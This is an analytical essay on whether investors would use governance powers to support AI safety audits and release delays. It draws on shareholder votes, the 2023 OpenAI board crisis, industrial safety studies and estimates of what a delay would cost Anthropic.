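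An auditor can protect a company's secrets by telling one fund only the audit's conclusion and leaving out the technical details. But the news that the model failed would still move the share price, so the company would need to publish the conclusion or get the fund to agree not to trade, as it would for a longer report.

A company can avoid most of these problems by giving the full report to the board committee and publishing the conclusion. The directors would get the evidence while they could still delay the release, and all shareholders would get the result at the same time. The company could also leave controlled or classified details out of what it publishes.

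Companies need to time publication carefully because investors can learn something from silence. If a company published a good result a week before each of its last four releases and then published nothing before the fifth, investors would guess that the model had failed. The company could publish on fixed dates, such as the first Monday of each quarter, and report every audit finished since the previous date. It would still have to announce a serious failure sooner if it wanted to discuss the failure with any investor who had not agreed to keep it confidential.

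## Whether investors would use these powers for safety

The three views on who should hold safety powers depend on different guesses about how investors would use them. No large developer has yet let its shareholders choose between an early release and a safer one, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it concerns milder requests from investors about AI, or safety in older industries.

### Votes on AI proposals

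Average shareholder support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Glass Lewis is a proxy adviser, a firm that investors pay for advice on how to vote. The table lists some of the best-supported proposals and some that resemble a request for a safety audit.

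| Meeting | What the proposal asked for | Votes for | Estimated support without the founders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apple, February 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% | No founder control |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on the risks of how it obtains data for AI | 36% | No founder control |
| Alphabet, 2025 | An independent assessment of how AI-driven advertising affects human rights | 14.3% | Roughly 44% |
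| Amazon, 2026 | A report on how AI and data centres affect its climate targets | 18.4% | No founder control |
| Alphabet, 2026 | A report on the risks of misusing outside data for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | A report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Formal responsibility for AI in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta, 2026 | A report on the risks of misusing outside data for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
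| Meta, 2026 | Action on data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |

The 2026 estimates for Alphabet come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which assumes that insiders voted all their ten-vote shares with the board. These are upper limits, because support among outside investors was lower if any insiders did not vote or voted for a proposal. The 2025 estimate applies the same proportions to the earlier vote. For Meta, *Meta AGM Results* by corpgov subtracts Mark Zuckerberg's votes from the votes against.

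None of these AI proposals would have passed even without the founders' votes, so founders' control doesn't explain why they failed. It does explain why the proposals to give every share one vote failed. The same outside shareholders were willing to defy management on that issue, with about 96% of them at Alphabet and 85% at Meta in favor, calculated by the same methods.

None of the proposals in the table asked for outside tests of an unreleased model or for a delay in deployment. The 2025 Alphabet proposal comes closest to a safety audit. According to PRI, it asked for a published third-party assessment and let the company leave out confidential information. It won more support than most requests for the company's own reports, so investors do not seem to object to independent reviewers as such.

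Investors are less keen on telling a board how to organise its work. Glass Lewis reports that a proposal for a workers' council on AI at Amazon got almost no votes. It concludes that investors hesitate to overrule a board unless they see a clear problem and a sensible remedy. Votes on child safety at Meta followed a similar pattern. In 2024 a proposal for a report on the subject got about 18% of votes, including, by the campaigners' estimate, most of those that management did not control. A 2026 proposal linking executives' pay to child safety got 3.4%, or about 11% excluding Zuckerberg's votes. On this evidence, a request for a published safety review would get more support than a bylaw imposing a waiting period.

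Investors' support also depends on a proposal's subject. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, sponsored the proposals on AI data at Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, which drew support well beyond conservatives. But a proposal asking Alphabet to report on AI bias against religious or political views won only 0.46% of votes, according to PRI's *Report on risks of discrimination in generative AI*.

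### The index managers

A shareholder campaign at Amazon or Microsoft would need votes from BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which together manage roughly a fifth of the shares in most large American companies. Vanguard voted for none of the 400 environmental and social proposals it considered in the 2024 American proxy season. BlackRock supported about 4% of such proposals worldwide in the year to June 2024 and less than 2% the year after. Both said many proposals were too prescriptive, had little to do with long-term returns, or covered things the company already did.

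Other large investors have been more willing. Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the British manager Legal & General backed the 2024 proposal at Apple. Proxy advisers may have less influence over such votes in future, because Glass Lewis plans to stop issuing standard recommendations in 2027 and instead help each client follow its own policy.

A developer could also answer a large minority vote by doing some of what the proposal asked, but clear examples are hard to find. Microsoft published its first yearly report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after 21% of its shareholders voted for a report on AI misinformation. But it had promised the White House the yearly report before that vote.

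Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025 and cited it when opposing the 2026 proposal on AI oversight. Earlier in 2025, Alphabet had settled a derivative suit over its antitrust violations by agreeing to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to set up a board committee of this kind, which is more than the shareholders who filed proposals got. The settlement explains the committee better than the proposal does, though *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats the committee as a case of a proposal changing the company's behavior before the vote.

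### The November 2023 crisis at OpenAI

Investors can put much more pressure on a board when they think their money is in danger. On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The commercial company's investors had no vote on the decision and could not remove the directors.

OpenAI's investors controlled money that the company and its staff wanted. Altman's dismissal put in doubt a purchase of employees' shares, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued the company at about $86 billion. Several investors lobbied for his return, and some looked into suing the board. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. By the following Wednesday, the company had agreed to take Altman back, and three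 of the four directors who had removed him were leaving.

The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to investigate Sam Altman's dismissal, interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Safety may therefore have contributed to the loss of trust, but the directors were not trying to stop a particular model.

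The crisis is strong evidence that investors and employees can defeat a board they cannot vote out. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a safety delay, because the old board never gave them a detailed reason for its decision. A board that published a failed test might keep more of its staff and investors. Still, the investors began campaigning for Altman before they knew whether he had hidden a danger, which is a reason to doubt that they would ask about safety first.

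### Pressure to move faster

Activist investors buy a stake in a company and campaign for changes that they hope will raise its share price. They have mostly asked companies to do more with AI. Miles, Rosewater and Williams, in *Activist Investors Are Holding Boards Accountable for AI Strategy*, describe demands to cut costs with AI, use it to enter new markets, and show investors how it will raise profits. They have seen few activists complain that a company was spending too much on AI, though they expect more if the returns disappoint. The three work at Morgan Stanley, which advises companies facing such campaigns and so benefits if boards take the campaigns seriously.

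Most of these campaigns concern companies that use AI. A retailer that buys more AI tools gives developers a reason to release better models, but it does not release a dangerous model itself. Investors have also asked a developer to spend less. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter Capital urged Meta to cut its yearly capital spending by at least $5 billion and limit its spending on virtual reality. Altimeter wanted higher profits, and a similar campaign could lead a developer to slow its AI work or cut its safety staff.

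Professional investors consider safety, but often as a cost. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to look for disclosure about safety incidents and testing, and to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models. An investor who followed this advice might use a safety audit to predict a delay and sell the shares.

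### Evidence from injuries and pollution

Researchers have measured how investors affect safety in industries where accidents are common enough to count. The study most relevant to safety audits is about American mines. Since 2010, mine owners that report to the SEC have had to include their safety records in their financial reports. Investors could already look up the same records on a government website.

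Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not report to the SEC, before and after the change. Relative to the other mines, those affected by the rule had 11% fewer safety citations and 13% fewer injuries. Their labour productivity also fell, by about 0.9%. This suggests that showing shareholders safety information can change what managers do, even without a vote.

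Investors can reduce pollution without meaning to. Pat Akey and Ian Appel found that chemical emissions fell by about 17% at the plants of companies that activist hedge funds had targeted. The drop seems to have come from lower production rather than cleaner methods. The hedge funds wanted better returns, and closing or shrinking unprofitable operations also reduced pollution.

Pressure for profit can also make work more dangerous. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found that injury rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher at companies that met or narrowly beat stock analysts' profit forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. Managers close to the forecast may be speeding up work or cutting safety spending to reach it. Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw found that injury rates fell by 11% to 15% after private equity firms bought listed companies, as one would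 expect if pressure from the stock market had led managers to take short cuts.

These studies are consistent with each other if investors reward whatever they can see. Investors always see quarterly profits, and they see safety when somebody reports it prominently. A mine has injuries every year, so investors can tell whether its safety is improving, but an AI developer might have no serious accident for years and then a very large one. Its shareholders would need to trust an auditor's judgement about a risk that had not yet caused any deaths.

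### What a 90-day delay would cost

How much investors would resist a delay depends partly on how much money it would cost. Anthropic raised its third-quarter revenue figure from $16.8 billion to $16.96 billion, which was 47% more than in the previous quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October to $81 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

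Suppose a release delay held Anthropic's revenue at $16.96 billion a quarter until the delay ended. If revenue would otherwise have grown at a rate *g* each quarter, a delay of *n* quarters would cost $16.96 billion × [(1 + *g*) + (1 + *g*)² + … + (1 + *g*)ⁿ − *n*] in sales.

| Growth without the delay | 90 days | Six months | 12 months | 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% a quarter | $1.7 billion | $5.3 billion | $19 billion | $78 billion |
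| 20% a quarter | $3.4 billion | $11 billion | $41 billion | $200 billion |
| 47% a quarter | $7.9 billion | $27 billion | $126 billion | $954 billion |

A 24-month delay lasts eight times as long as a 90-day one but costs 46 times as much at 10% growth and 59 times as much at 20%, because the missed growth compounds. The last figure in the table is unrealistic as a forecast, since it assumes that Anthropic would otherwise be earning almost $1.5 trillion a year by the end of 2028.

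The 90-day figures probably overstate the immediate loss. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, and it says customers want more than its computers can supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A company with no spare capacity may lose little by delaying a new model, unless the new one is cheaper to run or can be sold at a higher price.

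The loss could also continue after the release. If growth resumed at 47% from the lower starting point, Anthropic would earn $11.6 billion less in the following quarter than without the delay. It might catch up if customers had only postponed their purchases, or fall further behind if they had moved to OpenAI.

When a company loses sales, it also avoids some expenses, so its profit falls by less than its revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers and another 19 cents on marketing and fees to partners. Losing $7.9 billion in sales would therefore reduce its profit by about $5.2 billion if it saved both kinds of expense, or about $6.4 billion if it still had to pay for the computers that serve customers.

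Anthropic would have to pay for about 80% of the $518 billion in commitments listed in an earlier draft of the prospectus, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. An exception was up to $84.5 billion of computing from xAI, most of which Anthropic could cancel on 90 days' notice.

Anthropic can afford a 90-day delay. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), and has since raised roughly another $100 billion by selling shares. A $6.4 billion loss would equal about 4% of the September figure alone.

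Two years would be much harder. Anthropic's commitments had reached $900.9 billion by the time of its listing, with about half due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). The half due by 2030 averages about $106 billion a year, compared with $68 billion a year in revenue if growth stopped. Over two years the company would be about $76 billion short before paying its staff. The bills will probably start lower and rise, so the shortage would appear later, but Anthropic signed these contracts expecting to grow.

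### Funding that depends on revenue

Some of Anthropic's backers can make a delay more expensive than the lost sales alone. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to undisclosed revenue targets. If a 90-day delay caused Anthropic to miss one, the money at risk could be several times the lost sales. Losing that funding would differ from losing sales, because Google would have received shares or debt in return and Anthropic could look for the money elsewhere.

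The chip maker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, from Anthropic in place of rent for equipment. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but those issued while Anthropic is failing to meet the agreement's revenue conditions carry 13%. If Anthropic issued all $42 billion at the higher rate, it would owe an extra $1.7 billion in interest in the first year. Broadcom could also convert those notes into shares at 85% of the market price, receiving stock worth about $49 billion for $42 billion of debt, at the expense of Anthropic's other shareholders.

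Amazon's financing depends on computing capacity, so slow sales alone would not stop it. A board that wanted the freedom to delay deployment could negotiate similar terms with Google and Broadcom, or ask them to suspend the revenue conditions while an independent reviewer's warning was unresolved. Shareholders who support caution could ask for either change without knowing anything about a particular model.

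### What shareholders would get for the money

Shareholders care about how a delay affects the company's value, as well as one quarter's sales. Suppose a delay moved all of Anthropic's future profits back by 90 days and changed nothing else. Investors who wanted a return of 10% a year would value the company about 2.4% lower, a loss of $35 billion at the listing valuation of $1.5 trillion. Someone who owned only Anthropic shares would break even if the delay also reduced by 2.4 percentage points the chance of an accident that destroyed the company.

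A universal owner would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in the risk of an accident. In the earlier example, a fund had 2% of its money in the developer, and an accident would take 20% off the value of everything else it owned. A reduction of about 0.2 percentage points would be enough for that fund, if the delay did not postpone benefits to the other companies it owned. Nobody can yet measure the risk from a new model that precisely, so two honest investors could read the same audit and disagree about whether to wait.

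Investors may fear slower growth far more than this calculation suggests. Prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October 2026. After a briefing on its finances that month, they lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). If investors thought a safety delay meant the company was falling behind, its value could drop by much more than $35 billion.

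So far investors have not reacted that way. The prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had put off training a new model for more than a month to protect it from theft, and warned that such pauses could delay revenue, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Investors still paid more than the price range the company had first proposed. On 30 November Amodei announced the delay of at least six weeks, and three days later the shares reached a record. Other news may explain the rise, and a pause in training does not immediately take a product away from customers. Still, the rise is some evidence against the claim that shareholders will always punish caution.

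### What would change the argument

A vote at Amazon or Microsoft on an independent review of the company's most capable model would be a good test, because no founder could block it. The proposal should ask for a published summary and let the board choose the reviewer, so that investors could not object to the details. If fewer than a fifth of shareholders supported it, people who want to give investors safety powers would have to explain why investors declined to use a milder one. If BlackRock or Vanguard voted for it, sceptics would have to reconsider their view that large investors care only about speed.

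A delay that costs investors money would be a better test than an advisory vote, which costs them nothing. For example, a listed developer might hold back a finished model for three months, publish an auditor's reason for the delay and estimate the lost sales. Sceptics should change their minds if its largest shareholders publicly supported the decision and kept their shares. The case for shareholder powers would be much weaker if those shareholders instead demanded an early release or sued the directors for neglecting their financial interests.

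People who prefer public authorities and independent auditors could learn most from Illinois, where compulsory audits begin in 2028. If a bad report lowers a developer's share price and the company then fixes the fault, investors will have strengthened the audit without any new powers. If the price doesn't move, the state will need larger fines. Amazon usually holds its annual meeting in late May, so a shareholder vote there in 2027 could come well before the first Illinois audit reports.
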